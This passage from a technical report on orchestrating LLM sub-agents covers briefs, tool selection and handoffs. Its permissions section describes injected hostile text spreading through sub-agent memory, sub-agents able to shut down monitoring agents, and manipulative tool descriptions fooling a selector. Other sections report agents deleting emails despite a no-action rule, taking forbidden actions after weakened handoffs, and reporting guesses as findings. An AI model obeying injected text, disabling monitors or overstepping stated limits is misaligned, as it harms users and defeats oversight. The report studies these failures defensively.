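| Orchestrator copies the file into the brief | 12,000 | 2,400 | 14,400 |
| Orchestrator writes a 200-token summary | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Orchestrator gives a 20-token path | 100 | 3,070 | 3,170 |
| A program inserts the file | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

A sub-agent given a file path has to make a 50-token tool call and reread about 4,000 tokens of earlier context, in addition to reading the file. The table leaves out later turns, when the sub-agent rereads the file whether it received a path or a copy. If the orchestrator writes out a copy, that copy also stays in the orchestrator's history as part of the tool call.

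Copying uses a lot of compute because the model has to write out every token again. It is still the right choice for short material whose exact wording matters, such as a user's requirement or an error message, especially if it exists only in the history. Pointing suits files and web pages that the sub-agent can open. It also gives the sub-agent the current version of a file, whereas a copy may be out of date after the next edit.

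A summary uses the fewest tokens, but it may omit what the sub-agent needs. Adding the file's path lets the sub-agent look up missing details. In this example, a summary with a path uses about 1,300 tokens if the summary is enough and about 4,400 if the sub-agent opens the file. Copying uses far more tokens than either.

When long material would otherwise exist only in the history, Anthropic recommends that sub-agents save it outside the conversation and return a short reference, which the orchestrator can pass on. Similarly, one agent in the proof-writing system searches Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, and leaves a memo about the useful results. The orchestrator attaches the memo when it starts a proof-writing agent, so that agent doesn't have to repeat the search.

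A brief should point only to sources that the sub-agent's tools can reach. A file in an earlier sub-agent's container may be out of reach, and a sub-agent that can search only the web won't find a decision that a team recorded in its internal chat.

### Letting a program select the context

In the steps so far, a model decides what goes into the brief, and nothing stops it from leaving out something important. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant with several agents, makes the same point about free-text delegation. Free text is flexible and easy to read, but the result depends on the orchestrator's wording, and there is no typed contract (a fixed list of required parts that a program can check). AOrchestra has a partial contract that requires an instruction and a model but makes context optional, so a brief with no context passes the check.

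*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system for the programming language Scala, takes a stricter approach. A program requests work from a model through a function call that specifies the type of the result. The model writes code to produce that result, and the compiler checks the code before it runs.

By default, one such call inside another is not isolated. It can use everything the surrounding code has defined so far, including intermediate results, so it sees more than the outer call did. To isolate a sub-agent, the developer puts the call in a separate function at the top level of the program. For the login test, it could look like this:

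```scala
def findCause(testOutput: String, paths: List[String]): Cause =
  agent("Find out why the login tests fail")
```

The code the model writes here can use `testOutput`, `paths` and the program's other top-level definitions. It cannot use local variables of the code that called `findCause`, so an abandoned idea stored there will not reach the sub-agent. A call that omits the test output does not compile. The developer can also define `Cause` to require a file, a line number and an explanation, which specifies the output format.

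Someone still has to choose the parameters. If `findCause` has no parameter for failed repairs, every sub-agent started through it may repeat them. The compiler checks only the type of each value, so it would accept an empty string as the test output. Zhao and colleagues warn that code with the right type can still do the wrong thing.

Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on 392 simulated customer-service tasks. A DeepSeek model solved 76.0% of them with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. A small Gemini model solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. The 14-point gap for DeepSeek is clear, although the researchers call its result "on par" with the ordinary agent. The test also didn't compare isolated sub-agents with ones that saw more, so the case for selecting context through parameters rests on the design and isn't yet supported by accuracy results.

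Programs simpler than a model can prepare part of a sub-agent's context. In the UT Austin lecture, one command saves the latest code changes to a file and another starts a reviewer with the instruction to read that file, so no model has to describe the changes.

A sensible division is to have a program supply information with a fixed form, such as the latest test result and the list of changed files, and have the orchestrator explain why an approach failed or which decisions matter. The program can also attach the user's messages in full, which preserves requirements that the orchestrator might otherwise reword. In the simulated login session, the user's two requests total only 85 tokens.

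### A worked brief

Suppose the orchestrator in the login example has tried a repair that failed. It wants a sub-agent to find the cause, and it will make the next repair itself. The shortest brief, at about six tokens, would be:

> Fix the failing login test.

A capable sub-agent could find the test without help, but it might repeat the failed repair, break the old login page, change the test to make it pass, or edit files the orchestrator is working on.

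An orchestrator may overcorrect for these problems by including everything it has. The table compares that overloaded brief with a good one. The sizes of the files, project instructions, test output, search results, analysis and edit come from Anthropic's simulated session, and the rest are estimates.

| Item | Tokens in overloaded brief | Tokens in good brief | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, limits and output format | 90 | 90 | Keep. The sub-agent cannot look these up. |
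| Contents of four files | 6,900 | 25 | Replace with paths. The sub-agent can open the files. |
| Project instructions | 1,800 | 0 | Drop. The sub-agent loads its own copy. |
| Full test output | 1,200 | 25 | Keep the command and the error. The sub-agent can run the tests again. |
| Results of a text search | 600 | 0 | Drop. One tool call reproduces them. |
| Orchestrator's analysis | 800 | 20 | Keep the conclusion and mark it as a guess. |
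| Edit from the failed repair | 400 | 35 | Summarise. The files no longer show it. |
| Requirement about the old login page | 20 | 20 | Copy word for word. It rules out some repairs. |
| **Total** | **11,810** | **215** | |

With invented details for the bug, the good brief could read:

```text
Objective: Find out why three tests in tests/auth.test.ts fail.
The task is done when one cause explains all three failures.

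Limits: Do not edit files. Another agent will make the fix.
Stop when you find a cause that the code supports, or after 15 tool calls.

Return: the cause, the file and line, the evidence, and anything
you could not check. Use at most 200 words.

Verified:
- "npm test -- auth" shows three failures: expected status 200, got 401.
- Extending the token's lifetime in src/api/auth.ts fixed the tests but
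  broke login on the old page. The change is no longer in the code.

Guess, not checked: the old token becomes invalid before the new one arrives.

Requirement from the user, word for word:
"The old login page has to keep working."

Start with: src/api/auth.ts, src/lib/tokens.ts, src/middleware.ts
```

At $25 per million output tokens, the overloaded brief would cost the orchestrator about $0.30 to write, and this one would cost half a cent. The sub-agent may still read all four files, but it can stop early if the first two explain the failures.

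The orchestrator could reasonably leave out its guess. The guess may save the sub-agent a search, but it can also mislead the sub-agent, as mistaken theories did in the experiment on unfinished code. If a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences, the orchestrator can withhold its guess and compare it with the sub-agent's answer afterwards.

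## Choosing which tools the sub-agent gets

The good brief for the login bug took 215 tokens. The sub-agent also has to read its tool definitions, which can take thousands more. The choice of tools limits what the sub-agent can do, including how much damage it can cause.

### Tool definitions take up context

A model learns about a tool from its definition, made up of a name, a description and a list of parameters. The program normally puts the definitions of all available tools into the context window, where they stay on every turn. The model relies on this text to pick a tool, so a poor description can lead it to the wrong one, as *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out.

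Tool definitions vary greatly in length. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), they average about 430 bytes, or roughly 110 tokens. In tests reported in *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026), 200 tools took about 47,000 tokens per turn, or 235 each. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a system whose 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens, or 950 each, and mentions set-ups above 134,000 tokens. Large lists often come from MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting outside services to a model, because each connected service adds its own tools whether or not the current task needs them.

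### Accuracy as the list grows

Early measurements suggested that long tool lists cause many wrong choices. In 2025, Gan and Sun tested RAG-MCP, a system that searches for matching tools, with lists of 1 to 11,100 tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes a clear decline in accuracy over that range. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the right tool about 98% of the time among 10 tools and 88% among 100.

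Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled test with newer models. They wrote office tasks involving accounting, email, file and calendar records, and varied only the number of tools in view. The extra tools were near-copies of the right ones, such as versions for another region or workspace. Across 21 combinations of model and settings, going from 8 to 128 tools lowered the success rate by 17.5 percentage points. The loss was 12.3 points when the system hid the unnecessary tools after the model's first call to a relevant one. When the full list stayed in view, the average task used 15,714 prompt tokens with 8 tools and 37,659 with 128.

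Most of the measured loss came from models running out of output tokens, not from choosing the wrong tools. The researchers limited each output to 1,024 tokens, which for many models included their reasoning. With 128 tools, 411 runs hit this limit, and 391 of them ended before the model had called any tool. For the six worst-affected set-ups, raising the limit to 16,384 tokens reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. In the eight set-ups that never hit the limit, the longer tool list changed the success rate by less than three points in either direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was an exception, losing 18.1 points even though it almost never hit the limit.

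The benchmark's automatic grader labelled 849 failures as "selection", but in all of them the model had made no tool call. A developer who sees many such failures should therefore check the output limit before shortening the tool list. Most current models seem able to choose from about 100 tools if they have enough output tokens to reason, though the list still uses tokens on every turn.

### A fixed list for each role

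In the simplest method, a developer decides in advance which tools each type of sub-agent gets. A searcher might get file reading and text search, for example, and an editor might also get a tool for changing files. No model has to select tools at run time, and each type's tool definitions are the same in every run, so the prompt cache can store them.

A fixed tool list fails when a subtask does not fit the role. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* gives the example of CodeR, which repairs software with five specialised agents. The verifier reads the other agents' results and can only answer yes or no to whether the problem is solved. If a proper check requires finding other files that the fault affects, the verifier has no tool for finding them.

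Neubig, who works on the OpenHands coding agent, recommends a few general tools instead. An agent that can write code, run code and browse the web can do most of what specialised tools do. The tool definitions stay short, but general tools are much harder to restrict.

### A list chosen for each subtask

AOrchestra's orchestrator chooses a tool set T for each subtask. Listing five tool names takes few tokens, but the orchestrator needs descriptions of all the available tools in its own context to choose among them. It also has to choose before the sub-agent has looked at anything, so it can easily miss a tool that only becomes necessary halfway through.

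Ruan and colleagues kept the tools constant when they compared contexts, so that comparison does not measure the value of choosing tools. In another experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,000 runs in which Gemini 3 Flash was the orchestrator. Using the trained model as orchestrator raised the GAIA score from 57.0% to 68.5%. But the training covered instructions, context and tools together, and the trained model also made 56% more attempts. The result therefore does not show whether its tool choices improved.

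Rai's experiment comes closer to a direct test, although it used single agents. The agents worked in a simulated company with 42 tools and 119 test tasks. They saw either every tool or only a subset that a small model had selected after reading the task. The subset averaged 2.6 tools.

| Model | Success with all tools, % | Success with subset, % | Tokens with all tools | Tokens with subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
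| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 82.4 | 26,602 | 15,099 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 86.6 | 16,779 | 10,439 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 56.3 | 74,608 | 35,547 |

The subset cut token use by 38% to 52%. With it, the weakest model solved 24 more tasks, Qwen solved four fewer, and Gemma solved the same number. So the main reason to give a capable sub-agent a subset of 42 tools is to save tokens. The tasks came from only 21 templates and the models ran without extended reasoning, so the differences may not carry over to other work.

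### Retrieval of matching tools

When there are hundreds of tools, their definitions may not all fit even in the orchestrator's context. A program can then compare the text of the subtask with each tool's description and give the sub-agent the closest matches. The comparison usually uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its retrieval program searched 121 tools in under 91 milliseconds and reduced the tokens used for tool definitions by 99.6%. When the program returned one tool, it was one of the right tools 92.1% of the time. But a subtask that needs three tools can't succeed with one, so developers should measure how often the program finds all the tools a subtask needs.

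Finding the right tools is much harder in a large collection. When Xu and colleagues had a program pick 16 tools out of 2,048 by matching words, the 16 included every required tool only 19.4% of the time. A two-stage search that first chose the service and then ranked its tools raised this to 77.8%. In Rai's tests, retrieval by embeddings found 65% of the needed tools when searching 200 tools and 44% when searching 2,000.

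Two causes are likely. First, *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a library from 100 to 500 scientific tools sometimes lowered accuracy. It attributes the drop to near-duplicates, such as two versions of the same calculator, which push the right tool out of the results. Second, a subtask's wording may not resemble the description of a tool it needs. For example, "Find out why the login tests fail" shares few words with "show recent changes to a file", although a recent change may well be the cause.

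Rai's selector addresses the second problem by deciding, for each of the 30 best matches, whether the task needs that tool, either directly or because its result feeds another step. It found every needed tool in 116 of the 119 tasks. It took about 1.6 seconds per task, and it can't recover a tool that the first search left out.

### Loading descriptions on demand

The sub-agent can also look for tools itself. It starts with a search tool and reads a tool's full definition only when it needs it. Anthropic introduced a feature of this kind, called tool search, in 2025. Searching lets the sub-agent revise its choice of tools as it gets more information, but it takes extra turns. The typical failure is that the sub-agent never searches for a tool because nothing in its context indicates that the tool exists.

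Rai tested on-demand loading with agents that searched for tools and then wrote a short script to call them, so that only the script's final output entered the context. Qwen's success rate rose from 85.7% with all tools in view to 99.2%, and it used 84% fewer tokens. With 2,000 tools, too many to list in its context window, it solved 9 of 10 tasks using about 12,000 tokens per task. Because Rai tested loading and scripting together, the experiment doesn't show how much on-demand loading contributed.

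Short tool definitions save tokens, but cutting them too far can lower a sub-agent's success rate. Rai removed the notes on what each tool returns, such as whether the result is a list and which fields it has. Nemotron's success rate fell from 55.5% to 16.0% and Gemma's from 89.1% to 66.4%, while Qwen's fell by less than two points. Token use went up for all three. The small sub-agents that an orchestrator uses to save money may need these notes most.

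Adding the selector to this set-up appeared to help the two weaker models and slightly hurt Qwen, but after 238 tasks the differences were still small enough to be due to chance. When Rai gave the agents exactly the tools that a correct solution uses, Gemma solved all 119 tasks. Rai treats this result as an upper limit because such a list reveals part of the plan. An orchestrator that already has a plan can give the same kind of hint by passing on only the tools the plan requires.

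### When the needed tool is missing

Leaving out a tool the sub-agent needs usually does more harm than including one it doesn't need, because without the tool it has to give up or improvise. For example, a sub-agent that can't run the tests might read the code, guess which ones would fail, and not make clear in its report that it guessed.

How often can a selector afford to miss one? Suppose a sub-agent solves 85% of subtasks with a short, complete list and none when a needed tool is missing. Let d be the accuracy it would lose by seeing the full list, and m the share of subtasks for which the short list is incomplete. The short list gives better accuracy when:

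0.85 × (1 − m) > 0.85 − d

This simplifies to m < d/0.85. With the 2.7-point loss left after Xu and colleagues raised the output limit, m must be below about 3%. Rai's selector just met that standard, with 3 misses in 119 tasks. With the 17.5-point loss under the tight limit, m can be as high as 21%. The better of the two retrieval programs missed a required tool 22% of the time, slightly above that threshold, though with 2,048 tools the full list may not be a realistic alternative.

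These thresholds are for an agent that fails if it isn't given a tool it needs. If the agent can request more tools, most misses only delay it, but the requests need a limit. In Rai's first version, an agent could keep requesting tools, and each request added more long tool definitions to its context. With 2,000 tools, it solved 4 of 10 tasks and used about 370,000 tokens per task. Rai then had the system search the whole collection again after a miss and allowed at most two further requests. With these changes, the agent solved 9 of 10 tasks and used about 34,000 tokens per task.

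If the system can't add tools during a run, the orchestrator should instruct the sub-agent in the brief to stop if it needs a tool it lacks, and to name that tool. The orchestrator can then start another sub-agent with a list that includes it.

### Permissions

An instruction such as "do not edit files" works only if the sub-agent follows it. If the sub-agent has no tool that can change a file, it can't change one, even if it makes a mistake or reads a misleading web page. Anthropic lists separate permissions as one of the purposes that sub-agents work well for.

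Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined what happens in a multi-agent system after hostile text has already influenced one agent. Such text can arrive in an email, for instance. They tested three open-source systems (OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero) and found four weaknesses, not all of which occurred in every system:

- A sub-agent can inherit its parent's full memory, including any hostile text in it.
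- It can receive many more tools than its job requires.
- It keeps its copy of the memory even after the parent has removed the hostile text.
- It can sometimes shut down other sub-agents, including ones that monitor or check the work.

Broad tool access is more dangerous when a sub-agent also inherits its parent's full memory. By default, OpenClaw gave sub-agents almost every tool, including the command line, file access and web browsing, so a sub-agent that inherited a hostile instruction also had the means to carry it out. If every sub-agent passes on its full memory, the instruction reaches all the sub-agents below it too. These weaknesses appeared with models from several companies, so choosing a different model does not remove them.

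A narrow brief partly protects the sub-agent from hostile text, because the sub-agent sees that text only if the orchestrator includes it. A fork lacks this protection because it copies the whole history. But a misled orchestrator may also write a harmful brief, so the limits on the sub-agent's tools should not depend on the orchestrator's judgement.

Cai and colleagues express the limit on tools as a rule:

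Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here b is the sub-agent, ρ(b) is its role, and τ gives the tools that the role permits, which are the only ones the sub-agent may access. Under this proposal, a program would register the permitted tools when the sub-agent starts and check every call against them. Nobody could change the list afterwards, and a parent could not grant a tool it does not have. Each part of memory would be labelled by sensitivity, and the sub-agent would receive only the parts its role may see. This works only if the labels are right. Running sub-agents would learn from a shared log when the parent has withdrawn something.

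These checks do not stop a sub-agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to call, but having fewer tools gives it fewer ways to do harm. In a test by Rai, hostile text in tool results led an agent to take a harmful action in 16 of 108 runs when it had all 42 tools. This happened in 10 of 108 runs when the agent wrote scripts instead, and never when it wrote scripts with about two or three selected tools. Rai says the last result is largely because the tools the attack needed were usually unavailable. The test covered only six tasks, and Rai wrote both the attacks and the defence.

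A manipulative tool description can also mislead the selector. Rai added one tool with such a description, and a general language model acting as selector included it in all 39 tasks. Two milder wordings had no effect. Rai concludes that a system should never treat a selector's output as authorisation. It is safer for a person or a fixed policy to set the largest set of tools each role may have, and for the orchestrator or selector to choose from that set.

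### Sixty tools reduced to five

Suppose the orchestrator in the login example has 60 tools and assigns a sub-agent to find out why the tests fail, but not to repair them. The tool groups below are invented, and the token counts use Rai's average of 235 tokens per tool definition.

| Group | Tools available | Tokens | Tools passed on | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 8 | 1,880 | 3 (read a file, search text, list files) | 705 |
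| Running code | 6 | 1,410 | 1 (run the tests) | 235 |
| Version control | 10 | 2,350 | 1 (show recent changes) | 235 |
| Issue tracker and chat | 16 | 3,760 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment and databases | 12 | 2,820 | 0 | 0 |
| Web | 8 | 1,880 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **14,100** | **5** | **1,175** |

The full tool list is about 65 times as long as the brief. The brief allows 15 tool calls, so the sub-agent produces up to 16 outputs, including its report. At the same cache prices as before, the full list costs the equivalent of 35,250 full-price tokens, and the short list about 2,900. At $5 per million tokens, the short list saves about $0.16 per sub-agent. If each tool definition were 950 tokens long, it would save about $0.65.

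The list leaves out the general command line because a command can change or delete a file as easily as an editing tool can. If it were included, the ban on editing would again depend on the sub-agent following instructions. The tool for running tests should accept only the name of a test, not an arbitrary command. Tests still execute the project's own code, so they should run in a container without passwords or access to live systems.

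Without the editing tool, the sub-agent can't temporarily add a line that prints a value, which is how developers often find a fault. If reading the code and running the tests don't reveal the cause, the sub-agent should report which value it needs. When the orchestrator expects this, it can give the sub-agent the editing tool in a separate copy of the code, where changes do no harm.

A fork is cheaper to run with the full tool list, because shortening the list would lose the cache discount on the copied history. With a history of 120,000 tokens and 16 turns, a fork that keeps all 60 tool definitions costs the equivalent of about 215,000 full-price tokens, while one that keeps only five costs about 303,000. The program can still limit the fork to those five tools by refusing calls to the other 55. The sub-agent may waste a few calls on tools it can't use, but it has the same permissions as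 with the short list.

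## What gets lost between orchestrator and sub-agent

An orchestrator can stop a sub-agent from changing code by withholding the editing tool, but it can tell the sub-agent that the old login page has to keep working only through the brief. A brief can go wrong in several ways. In the table, the orchestrator has asked a sub-agent to repair the login bug itself.

| Loss | What the brief does | What the sub-agent does |
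|---|---|---|
| A fact left out | Omits the repair that failed | Tries the same repair again |
| A detail invented or out of date | Gives the token's lifetime from before the last edit | Works from the old value without checking it |
| A requirement reduced to a remark | Notes that some people "may still use" the old login page | Mentions the page in its report and breaks it anyway |
| A decision never written down | Leaves open the names of new error codes that another sub-agent's code has to read | Picks its own names, so the two parts fail together |

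A repeated repair at least shows up as wasted work. The other losses can all end in a report that the job is done.

### Missing facts and wrong details

A sub-agent can often recover a missing fact from the files, but this takes extra steps. In the takeover experiment by KC and Budathoki, agents given only the files worked longest when the previous agent had already seen a test fail and tried another edit. The median run from those points took 122 events with Qwen and 191 with Devstral, compared with 99 and 175 across all interruption points.

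A prohibition is harder to recover because it often exists only in the conversation. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which the agent had summarised its history to free space. Users had set 269 constraints before the summaries. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition. An orchestrator writing a brief may leave out prohibitions for the same reason.

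In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing at first. After a summary replaced its history and a neutral message told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had left out the rule in 28 of those 30. It had also left out the rule in 47 sessions without any deletions, so the absence of deletions doesn't show that the summary kept the rule.

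Wrong details are hard to notice because they give the sub-agent something definite to work from. Stojanovska and colleagues report that when GPT-5 described a 2026 novel as a film in its brief, the sub-agent found the correct book in its search results three times but still guessed 1913.

### When a requirement stops restricting anything

A brief can mention a requirement without keeping it binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) distinguishes semantic availability, meaning the information is still in the text, from operational preservation, meaning it still limits what the next agent may do.

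In the main example, an agent has to send a redacted summary to a vendor before a deadline. External sharing requires a security review, and a reviewing agent correctly identifies that the approval is missing. In the handoff, however, the approval is described as a formality that can follow later and shouldn't get in the way of meeting the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the summary.

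Sun and colleagues call an unmet condition of this kind a blocker and describe it with four fields:

z = (s, q, o, f)

- **s, the stop status**, states that an action is not allowed for now: do not send the summary.
- **q, the prerequisite**, is what has to happen first: approval from the security review.
- **o, the owner**, is whoever has the authority to resolve it.
- **f, the fallback**, is what the agent may do in the meantime: request approval.

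The handoff in the example kept the prerequisite as a topic but dropped the stop status, so the approval no longer restricted anything.

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes, with five models in six configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, a second call wrote the handoff, and a third call, the executor, chose an action from a fixed list. The executor saw the task and the handoff but not the full policy record. The researchers used only episodes in which the reviewer had found the blocker, so a failure could not come from the reviewer missing it.

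Some handoffs passed the blocker on unchanged. For the others, the researchers had the model shorten the text, fit the blocker into an existing plan or leave the approval to the next agent, among other changes. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it or left out parts needed to act on it.

| Treatment of the blocker | Episodes | Deactivated, % | Forbidden actions, % |
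|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged | 336 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed repeatedly | 72 | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Responsibility deferred to the next agent | 120 | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Surrounded by repeated claims of low risk | 72 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Weighed against an earlier exception | 120 | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Compressed with the fields kept | 72 | 27.8 | 0 |

Repeated compression deactivated the most blockers, but deferring responsibility led to almost twice the rate of forbidden actions. This is probably because a compressed note only leaves information out, while one that defers responsibility can also give the next agent grounds to proceed. In one such case, an old memory note came to look like authorisation. Outdated information caused similar harm when a handoff presented an expired exception, granted for a different purpose, as a precedent.

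**Repairing the handoff.** The researchers then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and either added the missing fields or changed only the executor's instructions. They ran each handoff through two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per condition.

| Change | Executor recognised the blocker, % | Forbidden actions, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 85.2 |
| All four fields restored | 99.2 | 0 |
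| All except the stop status | 40.6 | 7.0 |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6 | 0 |
| All except the owner | 92.2 | 0 |
| All except the fallback | 91.4 | 0 |
| Same handoff, executor checks for visible authorisation | 77.3 | 1.6 |
| Same handoff, strict authorisation check | 85.9 | 0 |

A related test added one field at a time to newly written handoffs. With no added field, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the prerequisite, which told the executor that approval was missing, lowered this to 73.4%. Adding only the stop label, which told it that the missing approval blocked the action, lowered the rate to zero.

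The authorisation checks prevented nearly all forbidden actions, but 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker. Another agent that later reads one of these handoffs without such a check could still go wrong. A developer who looks only at the final action would not see the deactivated blocker.

The experiment's percentages show what can happen under pressure, and ordinary handoffs may fail much less often. The prompts deliberately encouraged handoffs to turn blockers into caveats, and the executor's instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. An executor that went ahead after such a handoff was therefore partly following its instructions. The tasks were also synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, and a single model response simulated all the steps of a repeated compression.

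Results also varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran with and without extended reasoning, chose 219 of the 272 forbidden actions in the main experiment. GPT-5.4-mini chose none, although 23% of its handoffs, controls included, had a deactivated blocker. The finding that handoffs weaken blockers is firmer, because five other models judged 240 handoffs without being told how the researchers had produced them. They rated the blocker as deactivated in 90% of the altered or partly repaired handoffs, compared with 2% of those meant to keep it intact.

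In the login example, the four fields could look like this:

```text
Stop: do not remove or disable the old login page.
Until: the user agrees to retire it.
Who decides: the user.
Meanwhile: if a repair would break the page, report the conflict.
```

### Decisions nobody wrote down

The login page requirement was in the history, so the orchestrator could have copied it. But a sub-agent also makes choices that haven't been written down anywhere yet. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) illustrates this problem with Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes.

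An orchestrator has to copy an existing game. It asks one sub-agent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that don't match.

Adding the user's original request to both briefs might prevent this misunderstanding. In a real product, though, the user has usually sent several messages and the orchestrator has called tools before dividing the work, and any detail from those steps can affect what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share context, including each other's full record of work, and not just single messages.

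With the full history, both sub-agents know which game to build, but the bird and the background may still have different visual styles. Yan's second principle addresses this: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Drawing a bird means choosing colours, line widths and a scale, even if the agent never states those choices.

Full traces don't help two sub-agents agree on a style if they start at the same moment, because neither has chosen one yet. Each makes its choices afterwards and sees only its own, so they can agree only by luck. If the two would independently make the same choice 90% of the time, they would agree on all of ten such choices only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

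*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested a programming version of this problem. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half the methods of a Python class, a unit of code whose methods share stored data. One was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which look items up by key. Their combined code passed 58% of the tests when they had a full specification and 25% when they had only the methods' names and parameters. A single agent's pass rate fell from 89% to 56% with the same reduction in detail.

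The single agent saw the code that sets up the shared data and had no preferred format, which gave it two advantages over the pair. When both agents in the pair also saw that code, they passed 57% on average across all levels of detail, while a single agent passed 72%. Chacón Sartori takes the remaining gap as evidence that the planted preferences don't explain the problem. But the agents still had those preferences in this test, so it doesn't measure how large the gap would be without them.

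In the study, another agent also merged code that the pair had written from the barest specification. Given that same specification, it reached 53%, with or without a list of the conflicts between the two halves. With the full specification and no list, it reached 89%. The agent may have rewritten the class instead of merging the halves, since a single agent did equally well from the full specification. Either way, it needed to know which design was right, and the list of conflicts didn't include that information.

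### Taking turns and keeping one writer

Newer models still have trouble when they write code at the same time. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents separate requests for the same project. Some requests conflicted unless an agent found a joint solution. For example, one user wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, another wants an option for descending order, and both changes affect the same line. Other requests required the two agents' code to exchange data. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

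| Set-up | Conflicting requests | Code that exchanges data |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Orchestrator with both requests, one sub-agent for each | 58 | 77 |
| Two agents in turn | 54 | 77 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents in parallel, exchanging messages | 20 | 63 |

Agents working in turn used about as many tokens as agents working in parallel. Working in turn helped because the second agent could see the first agent's code, and with it many of the first agent's decisions. In 58% of the cases where parallel agents failed on conflicting requests, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. A sub-agent's report that its tests pass is therefore weak evidence that its work will fit with the rest.

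The orchestrator did almost as well as the single agent, which suggests an agent that knows both requests can brief two others well enough to avoid most conflicts. The advantage was less reliable in six set-ups with open models, where orchestrators averaged 46% on conflicting requests, compared with 60% for a single agent and 19% for unaware agents working in parallel.

The second agent overwrote the first agent's edits in 30% of handoffs when it could also see the record of those edits, up from 15% when it could not. The transcripts suggest that it compared the edits with its own request and took them for mistakes. The record showed who had changed what, but not the other user's request, which was the reason to keep the change.

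By April 2026, Yan had decided that for most work at Cognition, only one agent should write and any others should contribute information or advice. Sub-agents can search code, review a change or suggest a repair, but the writer decides what to do with their findings. For Flappy Bird, one agent would draw both the bird and the background, while a sub-agent looked up how fast the original bird falls. The writer sees its earlier choices before it makes the next one, and no other agent is making a conflicting choice at the same time.

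An older technique failed for a related reason. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread the description because of slight ambiguities, and by 2025 most tools let one model decide on the edit and write it in a single step.

The rule prevents agents from saving time by writing in parallel, and Cognition doesn't apply it to large projects, where one Devin manages others. Yan describes an unsolved problem with this arrangement. A sub-agent may discover something that should change the others' work, but models rarely pass it on unless developers train or prompt them to.

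If several sub-agents have to write in parallel, the orchestrator should make the shared decisions first and put them in every brief. For the game, those could be the screen size, a list of colours and the names of the functions that connect the parts.

### What each remedy fixes

Copying requirements word for word prevents the orchestrator from softening them, but the orchestrator can still omit them. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any constraint to a separate list, which a program then attached to the summary. The share of constraints that survived rose from 1–12% to 90–95%, depending on the type of conversation. On questions with two possible answers, the next model followed the constraint 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing.

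A sub-agent can still break a quoted rule when the rest of the brief conflicts with it. When the researchers repeated the rule about emails right after the summary, the agent still deleted some emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In the session they describe in detail, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. The orchestrator should therefore check that the objective doesn't contradict the requirements it quotes.

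Fixed fields help with omissions and with weakened requirements. A program can reject a brief if the stop status or the owner is missing. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls the gradual loss of a constraint's force "constraint drift". It proposes going further by making safety constraints signed records, which would pass to every sub-agent and which the system would check before critical actions.

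Fields can also hold shared decisions, such as data formats, once the orchestrator has made them. Examples seem especially useful here. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, the pair of agents lost 15 points when the worked examples were removed from the specification, more than after any later cut.

Access to the original record lets a sub-agent look up a missing fact or check a doubtful one, but only if it suspects a problem. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The project files already contained most of what the agents needed. The saved history may be more useful for recovering forgotten rules, since the scores didn't measure whether agents followed them.

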